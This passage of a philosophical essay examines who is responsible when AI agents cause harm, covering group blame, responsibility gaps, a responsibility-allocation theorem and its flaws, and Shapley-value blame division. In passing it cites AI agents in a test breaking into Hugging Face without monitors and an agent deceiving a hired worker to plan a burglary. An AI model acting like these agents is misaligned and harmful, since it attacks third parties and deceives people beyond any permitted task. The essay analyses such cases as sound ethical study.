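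Piovarchy's own view is that a group is blameworthy when its action reflects an objectionable judgement about what matters, even if it could not have judged otherwise. The hospital told its agent to build up stock and gave it no reason to leave any for others. If that instruction reflects the hospital's priorities, so does the order for 300 boxes, whether or not Dana is there. But if the agent meant to order 30 boxes and a software fault changed the number to 300, the order reflects no judgement about the clinic.

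Piovarchy's view seems to explain deliberate blindness better, while Storrs-Fox's explains why the hospital would not be culpable for the software fault. But many people will resist one consequence of Piovarchy's view. He argues that psychopaths may be blameworthy because they can understand that an act will hurt someone and treat that as no reason to refrain. A purchasing agent that registered the clinic's warning and ignored it might seem to do the same. Anyone who wants to blame ACME but not the agent has to explain why the company's judgement counts as its own and the agent's does not.

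### If AI systems can respond to moral reasons

Storrs-Fox, writing in 2024, limits his second step to current and near-future systems. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that leading models do badly when researchers grade their moral analysis against human-written lists of relevant considerations. When models wrote such lists, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations on the human lists. A model that can do this would probably identify the clinic's patients as morally relevant.

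Noticing a reason is different from acting on it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined more than 600 responses by 13 language models to six classic moral dilemmas. Some models' moral justifications systematically failed to match the actions they chose. The models also gave much the same kind of reasoning for very different dilemmas, which suggests they had learned how moral reasoning sounds. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on work by Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

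A more direct test would give the purchasing agent many versions of the distributor's message, varying whether the clinic needs the gloves and randomly changing details such as the clinic's name. An agent that responds to moral reasons should leave boxes for the clinic when it needs them, whatever the clinic's name, even if the agent's instructions reward large stocks. Passing would be good evidence of what *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls moral competence, the capacity to identify and weigh what matters morally. The overview distinguishes this from moral agency, which also includes acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for one's conduct.

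If AI agents came to have the moral grasp that Storrs-Fox describes, most of his argument would still hold, but its conclusion about humans would not. A group would still need members with moral grasp in the right places, but those members could be machines. An agent that considered every order carefully might then do more to keep the hospital answerable than Dana, who has 14 seconds for each. List's account leads to the same result, because it allows a group's ability to respond to moral reasons to come from either people or software.

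### Machines with an engineered past

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, even if it had every other relevant capacity, because engineers design its values. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to have its values. Suppose someone secretly rewires a kind man overnight so that he wakes up wanting to cheat his neighbours. He may reason well about how to do it, but the plan does not seem to be fully his own. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot with engineered values is in a similar position.

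Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a group of humans and machines cannot be morally responsible as a collective. They also reject the view, held by some writers, that a robot in such a group could carry part of the responsibility for what the group does. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either.

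Storrs-Fox places the blame on the group and relies on its human members to make that possible, so the claim about partial responsibility does not by itself count against him. A group can deserve some blame even if one of its members deserves none. For example, a company that committed fraud may have a new employee who knew nothing about it. The broader claim does conflict with his position, but defenders of the argument from history face a difficulty, because founders design companies too. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan, 2023) argues that organised groups which are clearly responsible create problems for existing accounts of how an agent's history matters.

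*Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* tries to keep both views by comparing designed machines to people under covert manipulation, but exempting collectives from the comparison because they depend on human persons. It also suggests that designers of future machines might specify so little in advance that the machines could be responsible. Trained language models may already be moving in that direction, since their developers shape their values without choosing each one. List similarly points out that parents do a great deal to shape who their children become but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

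A machine that can never be responsible may still affect whether its user is responsible. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025), Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, including Hakli and Mäkelä, imagine a woman called Mari whose severe personality disorder leaves her unable to choose freely how she handles her emotions. A smart shirt that improves her impulse control could make her a responsible agent in that part of her life. Mari and the shirt form one extended agent rather than a group, because the shirt is not autonomous. A program that only highlighted the clinic's message for Dana might similarly enable her, and through her the hospital, to act on what she already understands. Telakivi and colleagues warn that such devices can also weaken their users' autonomy and so reduce their responsibility.

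### Whether blame requires feeling

A different objection applies to human organisations as well as mixed ones. According to Piovarchy, the philosopher Thompson argues that blame aims to make wrongdoers feel guilt and remorse. A company can conclude that it broke a rule, and it can apologise, but Thompson holds that it cannot care about the people it hurt. List quotes Robert Sparrow's related point about autonomous weapons, that we cannot hold a machine responsible if we cannot punish it. Punishment normally means making someone suffer, and there is no good evidence that switching off a purchasing agent would make it suffer.

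One reply is that caring may just mean valuing something and acting on that value, as a company does when it buys safety equipment at the expense of its profits. This would allow us to blame groups, but also machines that behave the same way. Another reply is that feeling is required, but groups can meet that requirement through their members. If a hospital's director feels ashamed of what "we" did to the clinic, and feels this as part of the job of speaking for the hospital, the shame might count as the hospital's own.

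The second reply would put humans in different places from Storrs-Fox's argument, which requires people whose judgement could have changed what the hospital did. If a hospital had a remorseful director and a fully automatic purchasing department, the director could supply the feeling without having influenced the order, and the hospital would still fail his fourth step. If both requirements are correct, a mixed group needs someone who could have prevented the wrong and someone who can regret it, though one person might do both.

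### What group blame can achieve

Even if some mixed groups are blameworthy, that may not help with most of the harm AI does. The philosopher Isaac Taylor examined several accounts of collective responsibility in a 2022 talk for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, and concluded that they would have limited use where no individual is responsible for harm from AI. In the published version, he adds that the accounts either do not apply or yield a kind of responsibility that does not remove the problems of having nobody to blame.

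The network around the gloves supports the first half of this. Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana have no common organisation, so the group that could deserve blame for the clinic's closure is the hospital, not everyone whose work contributed to it. The second half depends on what people want from blame. The hospital can give the clinic's patients an apology and a change of policy, but if they want a wrongdoer to suffer, blaming the hospital may not satisfy them.

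In a reply to Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that the problem rarely arises with military technology, because one or more people are almost always clearly responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. This is persuasive when a commander sends a weapon into a place where civilians are likely to be. It is less persuasive when many organisations each reasonably decide to use the same software. Chen had no obvious reason to refuse an agent that nine other hospitals were using, and someone who decides to deploy something is not automatically fully to blame for everything that happens afterwards.

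### Whether blaming the group protects its members

Blaming the hospital could let its managers avoid responsibility. If a court fines the hospital, the money may come out of patient care while the people who set the purchasing agent's goals keep their jobs. List reports one reviewer's suggestion that professional rules could bar people guilty of bad conduct from practising again, since it is hard to punish a company with anything except fines.

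In principle, however, blaming one person for a harm does not reduce the blame that others deserve. If two people push a stranger off a pier together, neither person's guilt is halved because the other helped. List and Storrs-Fox both hold that members can remain responsible when the group is. List sometimes writes as if each harm called for a certain total of responsibility, with the group bearing whatever its members cannot. This framing, which his three conditions do not require, makes it tempting to excuse the members once the group has accepted its share.

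List holds that a member is responsible for a group's action only through a relevant role, such as knowingly carrying it out, authorising it or designing the organisation that produced it. He describes similar roles for people who operate, authorise or design AI systems. Dana has the first kind of role if she knowingly approves the order for 300 boxes. The board has the second if it authorised automatic purchasing, and Chen has the third if Chen set the agent's goals. A nurse who only used the gloves has none of these roles, although she is as much a member of the hospital as the others are.

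These roles also limit what a hospital can gain by removing Dana. On Storrs-Fox's argument, the hospital might escape blame for the orders that follow, but the managers who removed her would have designed the arrangement and the board would have authorised it. If they did so to shield the hospital from blame, their motive would make them more blameworthy.

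## Whether emergent harm can leave nobody responsible

The ten hospitals together caused the glove shortage, but they are not a group agent that anyone could blame. If nobody at any of the hospitals deserves blame either, then nobody is responsible for the shortage. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether machines create such cases, and in 2026 two researchers published a theorem meant to prove that they do.

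### The argument from learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with machines that do not learn. An operating manual describes how such a machine will behave, so people who follow it know what to expect and take on responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

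Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that go on learning after they leave the factory:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently in the light of them.
2. For someone who makes or operates a machine, this means being able to predict what it will do.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so nobody can predict what it will do in a particular case.
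4. Therefore neither the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible for what it does in that case.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. Our sense of justice nevertheless requires someone to be responsible.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have foreseen this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the elevators were not necessarily defective. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then injures a small child while running around the apartment.

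The third step is weaker than it looks because responsibility normally requires foreseeing the kind of harm, not its details. A driver who speeds past a school is not excused by not knowing which child would step out. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that this executive would wait on that day, but anyone who designs elevators that experiment on their passengers can predict that some passengers will have a long wait. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, though he treats that as separate from responsibility for the wait. The maker of the robot dog could also have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might run into someone. A responsibility gap therefore remains only where nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm.

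The glove shortage may have been such a harm, but it didn't require any machine to learn. Each purchasing agent could have followed a fixed rule that Ben understood perfectly, and the shortage would still have surprised Dana, because it depended on what the other hospitals ordered. The argument can cover networks if its third step refers to machines that react to one another instead of machines that rewrite their own rules.

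The sixth step matters just as much. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, society absorbs the cost, and nobody feels that a culprit is missing. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, draws on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich to separate such accidents from real gaps. On his account, a gap exists when something that is only minimally an agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same would have been responsible.

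The original glove shortage probably fails the last condition. A human buyer who saw the distributor's stock fall might well have ordered an extra 100 boxes, and few people would blame the buyer for a shortage that nine such orders caused together. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better candidate, because human hackers would clearly be to blame for doing the same thing. Whether it leaves a gap depends on whether anyone at OpenAI is responsible for the attack itself, or only for supervising the tests badly.

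### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Writers often equate this older problem with a responsibility gap.

A responsibility gap and the difficulty of tracing blame among many people can each occur without the other. Matthias's argument for a gap needs only one person and one machine, and the discursive dilemma seems to produce a gap with a committee of three. If thirty clerks each sign a document that they know to be false, an investigator may struggle to work out what each signature contributed, but the clerks are still to blame. A complete record of what everyone did and knew would help to tell the two problems apart. If the record shows enough blameworthy conduct to match the harm,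 the only difficulty was finding that conduct. If it shows that all thirty clerks acted reasonably and the result was still terrible, nobody could identify a culprit even with better records.

*Responsibility Gaps* similarly warns that many small contributions to a large outcome can lead to a gap, without treating every case of many hands as a gap. Ten deployers, ten approvers, Ana, Ben and the developers of the language model all contributed to the glove shortage, but that alone does not show that nobody is to blame.

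### More people to question than anyone can manage

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI does harm, there is usually too much responsibility rather than too little. He means what he calls strict moral answerability, which requires no fault. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. They owe the victims an explanation and a justification of what they did, and sometimes an apology.

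Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would add insult to their loss. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not vanish when someone fails to act on it. A parent who has a reason to take the children to the beach today but cannot has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who has failed to avoid an accident has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

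Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds it up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and interface designers whose work contributed. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer, but it does not remove it. Someone is exempt only if their work played no part in the crash, as with the designer of a backup system that would have caused the same crash if the first fault had not already done so.

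When so many people are responsible, holding all of them answerable may be impossible in practice, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. How serious this is depends on how many people are involved. The glove shortage involves perhaps a few dozen, so an inquiry could question them all. An inquiry into harm done by Moltbook's agents might have to question about 100,000 owners. Kiener suggests that someone who is already answerable can volunteer to take responsibility, so that others can fairly direct their questions to that person.

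Answerability resembles accountability more than blame, so a defender of the gap can accept everything Kiener claims about Carol and Dan and still insist that nobody is to blame for the crash. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed, and he doubts that people would still need blame if everyone involved reliably answered for their part. They would need it only where the answers revealed a fault. This is convincing for the glove shortage, where the hospitals mainly want to know what happened and how to prevent it from happening again. It is less convincing when victims want someone to have done wrong, as well as someone to talk to. Kiener could fairly ask why they need that, and he would, but many bereaved people would think the answer obvious.

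### Attempts to reduce or dismiss the gap

In *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), the philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda argues that AI has not created a new kind of responsibility gap. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, people and machines can together form responsible collective agents. If they are moral agents that cannot bear responsibility, or are not moral agents at all, only the people around them can be responsible, which leads back to the problem of many hands. A 2025 article of the same title develops the argument. Llorca Albareda does see something new in what people may have to answer for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and in the sheer number of systems in use.

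The problem of many hands describes the glove shortage well. But calling missing responsibility a problem of many hands does not solve it, since there can also be too little blame when many people contribute to a harm. The description also fits awkwardly when only one person is involved. If a hobbyist builds a learning robot alone and it does something nobody could have expected, there are no other people who might be responsible.

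Peter Königs goes further and calls the gap a philosophical mirage. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, he holds that AI systems do not cause harm independently of actions for which their developers and users are responsible, and that the harm comes from those people's recklessness or malice. That is often true, but in the glove shortage as described, everyone could have been careful and well-meaning. Königs also doubts that gaps would be much of a problem even if they existed. The glove shortage supports him on this point, because the hospitals can replace the gloves, share the cost and change how they order without deciding that anyone deserves blame.

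John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or harms somebody, and people suffer from having to make it. Handing the choice to a machine could spare them that suffering, even if nobody is then responsible for the result. This argument defends a gap that people create knowingly and for a good reason, not one that appears because ten hospitals failed to notice that they were watching the same number.

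Victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame, but compensation does not make anyone responsible for the harm, and an apology may not either. If a new chief executive apologises for something that happened before she arrived, the victims may feel that nobody who owed them an apology has given one.

### A theorem about loops

These arguments rely on judgements about cases. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace them with a proof. They consider networks in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, and they count both as participants who can hold a share of responsibility. They then lay down four conditions, or axioms, that any fair way of assigning those shares should meet:

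1. Attributability: a participant has a share only if a different action by that participant would have changed the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share reaches some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

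The theorem depends on how independent the AI agents are, and Tibebu and Shemtaga measure two kinds of independence. Executive autonomy is the chance that an agent does something its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not reveal. An agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, and the lowest value among the AI agents in the loop sets the limit for everyone.

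Suppose a forecasting agent predicts how many gloves Dana's hospital needs, a purchasing agent proposes an order, and Dana accepts or changes it. Her decision goes back to the forecasting agent, forming a loop. Both AI agents score 0.9 on each kind of autonomy, so their compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that Dana can predict 19% of an agent's behaviour: the 10% that follows her own wishes, plus the 9% (a tenth of the remaining 90%) that is based on beliefs she shares. Because every participant's forecast of the outcome depends on predicting at least one such agent, they conclude that nobody in the loop can give the outcome a probability above 0.19. They apply the same limit to the AI agents, which cannot fully predict how the rest of the loop will respond to them.

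The foreseeability bound then caps each share at 0.19, so the three participants can hold at most 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 in total. Completeness requires the shares to sum to 1, which leaves at least 0.43 that nobody is responsible for. If only humans can bear responsibility, only Dana can hold a share, and the unassigned part grows to at least 0.81.

In general, a loop of n participants with compound autonomy A can hold at most n(1 − A) of the responsibility. This is less than 1 whenever A is greater than 1 − 1/n, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon. The threshold is 0.5 for two participants, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The first three rows below come from their invented examples, and the last is the hospital loop.

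| Loop of three | Compound autonomy | Most that each can hold | Most that all three can hold | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor, a diagnostic system and a treatment system | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 | 0 |
| Traders and trading agents | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | 0 |
| The same, with more independent agents | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Dana and two purchasing systems | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.570 | 0.430 |

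Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that above the threshold, audits and oversight boards cannot help unless they make the agents less independent. In their view, an organisation must then reduce the agents' autonomy, relax the limits on individual shares, or accept that some responsibility falls on nobody. They hold that an organisation whose network has no such loops never faces this choice, however independent its agents are.

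They also generated 3,000 artificial networks by computer, and responsibility was left over in exactly the ones the formula identified. As they acknowledge, this checks that the calculations agree with the theory. It does not show that the theory describes any real network.

### What the theorem gets wrong

The proof never uses the third axiom. The contradiction follows from the other three and the claim that foresight cannot exceed 1 − A, so the result depends on whether those are right.

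Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's objection that responsibility is not a pie, where each extra wrongdoer leaves a smaller slice for the rest. In the earlier example of two people who push a stranger off a pier, both are fully to blame, so their shares would correctly add up to 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the legal rule that can make each of several defendants liable for a whole harm, but that rule fits Zimmerman's view better than theirs.

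The theorem combines a rule suited to dividing costs with a rule meant for limiting blame. Shares should sum to 1 when people split a bill, because it has to be paid exactly once. But the foreseeability bound doesn't suit a bill, since people often agree to pay for things they could not foresee, as insurers do. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring the shares to reach only some lower total, such as 0.5, and point out that the impossibility then returns at a higher level of autonomy. They are right, but for three participants the new threshold is 0.83, and the hospital loop falls below it.

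The foreseeability bound also gets the role of foresight wrong. Suppose an engineer starts a test that she knows has a 1% chance of blowing up a factory and killing the night shift, and the factory blows up. The axiom limits her share of the responsibility to at most 0.01. Most people would say that she is fully responsible because she knew about the risk and took it anyway. Foresight matters to blame because it gives a person a reason to stop, and she had a very good reason even though the chance was only 1%.

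Her case also shows that the conflict has little to do with AI. She acted alone, without a loop or an AI agent, and the axioms still leave 0.99 of the responsibility with nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a fair assignment always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' predicted probabilities add up to at least 1. For an unlikely disaster, the sum may be far below 1.

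For likely outcomes, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose the purchasing agent picks one of ten suppliers for reasons that nobody else can see, and all ten usually deliver late. Dana cannot predict which supplier it will choose, but she can predict a late delivery with 90% confidence because deliveries are late nine times out of ten. An outcome can therefore be likely even when a participant has little information about the agent. An intermediate formula in the paper's appendix adds the contribution of the participant's information to the outcome's ordinary frequency. The final bound of 1 − A does not follow because it omits that frequency. If all three participants could predict the late delivery at 90%, the most responsibility they could hold in total would be 2.7, and none would be left unassigned even at a compound autonomy of 0.81.

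Another problem is that the theorem excludes people outside the loop by definition. It applies to outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, so Ana and Ben have no share. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop produces outcomes of this sort, because an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the members act. That may be true of a bystander, but it is false of Ben, who wrote the purchasing agent's rules, and of Ana, whose tool supplies the figures those rules use. Neither takes part in deciding this week's order, but both could have changed its contents by building something different.

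Excluding Ana, Ben and Chen changes the sum. If the ceiling of 0.19 applied to them as well, the six people and machines could together hold 6 × 0.19 = 1.14, which is enough. A modeller may have good reasons to treat earlier design decisions as fixed while studying a single week, but should not then conclude that nobody is responsible for what the design led to.

The formula also gives an odd result for larger loops. If seven clerks joined the hospital loop and passed messages along, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.9, and no responsibility would be missing. Anyone worried about the problem of many hands would expect seven more people to make matters worse.

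Only a modest point about the axioms holds. If nobody's share of the blame can exceed the probability of harm they could have foreseen, and the shares must add up to the whole, then some of the blame for harm that hardly anyone expected will be left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest avoiding this by assigning responsibility to coalitions and using the Shapley value, a method from game theory.

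### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern had already worked out a method of this kind in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019). They begin with 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own restraint would change nothing, and overfishes too. Together they empty the lake, but each seems almost blameless when judged alone, because his own choice didn't make any real difference.

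Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. They ask how much its members could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and at what cost. If p is the probability as things stood and q is the probability if they had coordinated, then

group blame = (p − q) × (N − extra cost) / N

where N sets how heavily cost counts, and the extra cost is zero if coordinating would have been no dearer. The group's blame is the highest figure that any feasible form of coordination gives. Fishermen who share no common language might find it almost impossible to coordinate, which would make the group's blame close to zero. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it would be high. This does not turn the fishermen into a group agent. The group's figure is only a step towards a figure for each person.

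Friedenberg and Halpern set three requirements for dividing a group's total blame among its members. The individual shares must add up to the total. Changing people's names must not change their blame. And if someone adds more to the blame of every possible group in one situation than in another, their own blame must not be lower in the first situation. Only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. A member's Shapley value is the average amount of blame they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

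In the second week of the glove example, nine hospitals ordered 200 boxes each and the tenth ordered 100, but the distributor had only 1,400. There would have been enough if at least five of the nine had ordered their usual 100. Suppose that the shortage was otherwise certain, and that any five or more of the nine could have prevented it by agreeing to order 100, at a cost of 20 on a scale where N is 100. The group's blame is then (1 − 0) × 80/100 = 0.8.

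If the nine hospitals join the agreement in a random order, the first four change nothing. The fifth makes the agreement work, which adds the whole 0.8, and the rest add nothing. Each hospital is equally likely to be fifth, so each receives 0.8 ÷ 9, or about 0.09. The tenth hospital, which was already ordering its usual amount, would add nothing at any point in the order, so it receives nothing.

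Including Ben changes the result. Suppose Ben could have prevented the shortage alone, at the same cost, by updating all the agents. Ben adds the whole 0.8 when four or fewer hospitals have already agreed, which happens half the time if the ten parties join in random order. Ben's figure is therefore 0.4, and the nine hospitals share the other 0.4, about 0.04 each. The calculation includes a designer whom Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem leaves out, and it assigns the full 0.8.

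The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs supply the probabilities. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either the beliefs of the person being judged or those that society thinks a reasonable person should have had. In their example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill. If a member thought that each colleague had a 60% chance of supporting it, and that social pressure could raise those chances, her share of the blame is 0.073 out of a group total of 0.390. If she had started with 40%, her share would be 0.125 and the group's total 0.560, because action would have been more urgent. If she had thought the pressure less effective, the group's blame would fall from 0.390 to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly, from 0.073 to 0.079, perhaps because a member's own vote matters more when the group can achieve less by acting together.

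This method still has a difficulty, because it limits the group's total blame to the risk its members could foresee. If everyone reasonably believed that the shortage had only a 1% chance of happening, coordination could have reduced the risk by at most one percentage point, so the group's blame could not exceed 0.01. The engineer who gambles with the factory would again receive little blame. But the method creates no gap in her case, because it does not require the other 0.99 to be assigned to anyone.

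It also still treats blame as a fixed total to be divided. The hospitals behaved identically in both versions of the example, yet each one's blame fell by half once Ben was included. A group should split a repair bill this way, but it is a strange way to judge people, for the reason Zimmerman gave.

### Decisions taken in turn

Two papers by Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov define responsibility without using probabilities. Someone is responsible for a harm only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. By this definition, the engineer is fully responsible, because she could have left the test alone. None of the nine hospitals is responsible for the shortage, because none could have prevented it without the others.

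In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider factories A and B, beside a river where 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. Each factory has 20 kilograms to dispose of, and A decides first. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does, so B is not responsible. A is not responsible either, because B could have killed the fish even if A had held back, so there is a responsibility gap.

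But A could have prevented the gap. If A had held back, B would have known that its own choice would decide whether the fish lived, and B would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility second-order, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. With a third factory there can be third-order responsibility, and so on. They prove that when n parties each act once, in turn and with knowledge of all earlier choices, someone is always responsible at some order no higher than n.

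This limits when gaps can occur, but the limit doesn't apply to the hospitals because they ordered without seeing one another's choices. The river case probably didn't contain a gap either. Factory A poured enough poison into the river to kill every fish, and few people would excuse A because B might have done the same. The definition comes from a principle that Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969 to reject it. In Frankfurt's counterexamples, someone chooses to do wrong while a scientist stands ready to force the same act if they waver. The scientist never has to interfere, and the person still seems responsible even though they could not have avoided the act.

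Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, add the opposite problem, diffusion, which occurs when two or more people are responsible for the same harm and each can blame the others. A sole decision-maker avoids both gaps and diffusion, and earlier researchers had proved that in some kinds of voting only a dictator can. Jiang and Naumov show that people who act in turn can sometimes avoid both without a dictator.

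In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest that requires a man and a woman in matching colours. Each can wear red, white or blue. If all three dress without consulting one another and choose different colours, the judges disqualify them and nobody is responsible, since nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann dresses first, then Bob, then Charles, either man could match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If the men dress first and Ann last, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she does not.

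Sometimes no order of decisions ensures that someone is responsible for a harm. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither could have guaranteed a reprieve, and reversing the order in which they decide would not change that.

Jiang and Naumov mainly show how hard it is to check a procedure for these faults. A procedure has no gaps if, for every harmful combination of choices, some person had an action that would have prevented the harm for every later choice by the others. Problems that alternate between "every" and "some" in this way become very hard as they grow. Ruling out gaps takes three such layers, ruling out diffusion takes two, and ruling out gaps at the second order of responsibility takes five. Surprisingly, ruling out gaps and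 diffusion together takes only two layers, which makes it easier in this sense than ruling out gaps alone. Small procedures can still be checked. If ten hospitals ordered in turn and each chose either 100 or 200 boxes, a checker would have only 1,024 combinations to examine, but every further hospital would double the number.

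## What each contributor answers for

Friedenberg and Halpern's method assigns Ben far more blame than any hospital because he could have prevented the glove shortage on his own. The method does not factor in who did the thinking. Dana takes part in the thinking behind an order whenever she reads it, and Ana never does, so Dana seems to have more to answer for.

### Thinking without blame, and blame without thinking

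Suppose burglars use an AI agent to plan a break-in at a pharmacy. The agent hires Eli through RentAHuman to watch the shop. It tells him that a delivery firm wants to know when to drop off parcels, and asks when the staff leave. He reports that they leave at six. The agent then asks whether a cleaner stays behind, and he goes back to look. Eli's answers change the plan, which in turn changes what he looks for, so by the two-way test he is part of the system that plans the burglary. But he is not to blame for it, because a delivery firm might well ask those questions and he had no reason to doubt the story.

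Now suppose the agent also asks where the alarm is and tells him to stay out of sight of the cameras. If he carries on, he shares the blame. He does the same kind of thinking for the system as before, but now he has good reason to suspect a crime.

People can also be responsible for harm even if they took no part in the reasoning that led to it. Nobody at OpenAI joined in the agents' reasoning about Hugging Face, but people there chose the test, launched the agents and ran them without monitors. They may have to answer for the attack because of those decisions. Dana is in a similar position if she approves the order for the last 300 boxes of gloves without reading it and the dialysis clinic closes as a result. She is to blame for contributing nothing to the decision, because reading orders is her job.

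Knowing whether someone was part of a cognitive system is still useful. A person who passes the two-way test had some control, because they could have changed the result, and may have had some knowledge, because they were receiving information from the rest of the system. Eli had control over the plan but did not know its purpose. An investigator who learns that Dana read an order still has to find out what it told her and what she could have done about it.

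### When a device takes over

A closer connection to a machine can even reduce a person's responsibility. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Jari, who buys a device to improve his memory. The device works well at first but then starts giving him vivid memories of things that never happened, much as language models sometimes invent facts. He begins to base moral decisions on these false memories. They also imagine Reko, who lets an AI assistant plan his days until its choices have replaced his own. They conclude that both men have lost some of their capacity for moral agency, but could probably recover it by giving up their devices.

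They separate the question of what makes up a cognitive system from the question of what makes up an agent. A device that helps its user make moral choices seems to belong to the agent, while one that undermines those choices seems to interfere from outside, even if both are equally involved in the user's thinking. It is therefore hard to settle who is responsible by first working out what belongs to the agent, because that already depends on how each device affects the user's moral abilities.

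Dana comes to resemble Jari if she believes whatever her purchasing agent tells her. She is then less to blame for approving a mistaken order than if she had doubted it and approved it anyway. Telakivi and colleagues think that responsibility in such cases depends partly on whether the user chose the device and knew the risks. Chen, not Dana, chose the purchasing agent, so Chen may bear some of the responsibility for Dana's misplaced trust.

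### Can the whole combination be responsible?

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson thinks that responsibility does belong to the whole system. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out.
2. People can do many things only with the help of tools, machines or other people, so what carries out such an act is the whole combination, which Hanson calls an extended agency.
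3. Therefore moral responsibility for the act belongs to the combination.

In one of Hanson's examples, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that the car cannot choose or foresee anything and is not responsible by itself. But nobody could be responsible for running the victim down unless it had happened, and it took both people and the car to make it happen. Hanson concludes that all three are responsible together.

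That reasoning is too broad, because it would also make the victim part of the combination responsible for his death. The murder required him to run into the street. Hanson allows us to ignore factors that hardly matter, such as the make of the car, or that are always present, such as gravity, but the victim's running is neither. In reply to an earlier article by Hanson, Giere (2008) had already made the general point in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that an object can be necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

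In Hanson's better argument, a girl learns to ride a bicycle, later learns to drive, and eventually becomes a president who can order a nuclear attack. She is the same careful person throughout, but her responsibilities become much greater. Hanson thinks this is because a woman with a bicycle, a woman with a car and a woman with nuclear weapons are three different agents. A simpler explanation is that the same person has stricter duties when she can do more damage.

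Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, accepts that a person and a tool can sometimes form one agent, as perhaps Otto and his notebook do, but holds that only the person can be responsible. He agrees with Hanson that taking away a reckless driver's licence breaks up the combination of driver and car, but notes that only the driver is bothered by the loss. He also doubts that most large systems are agents, because they have no central person whose intentions they carry out.

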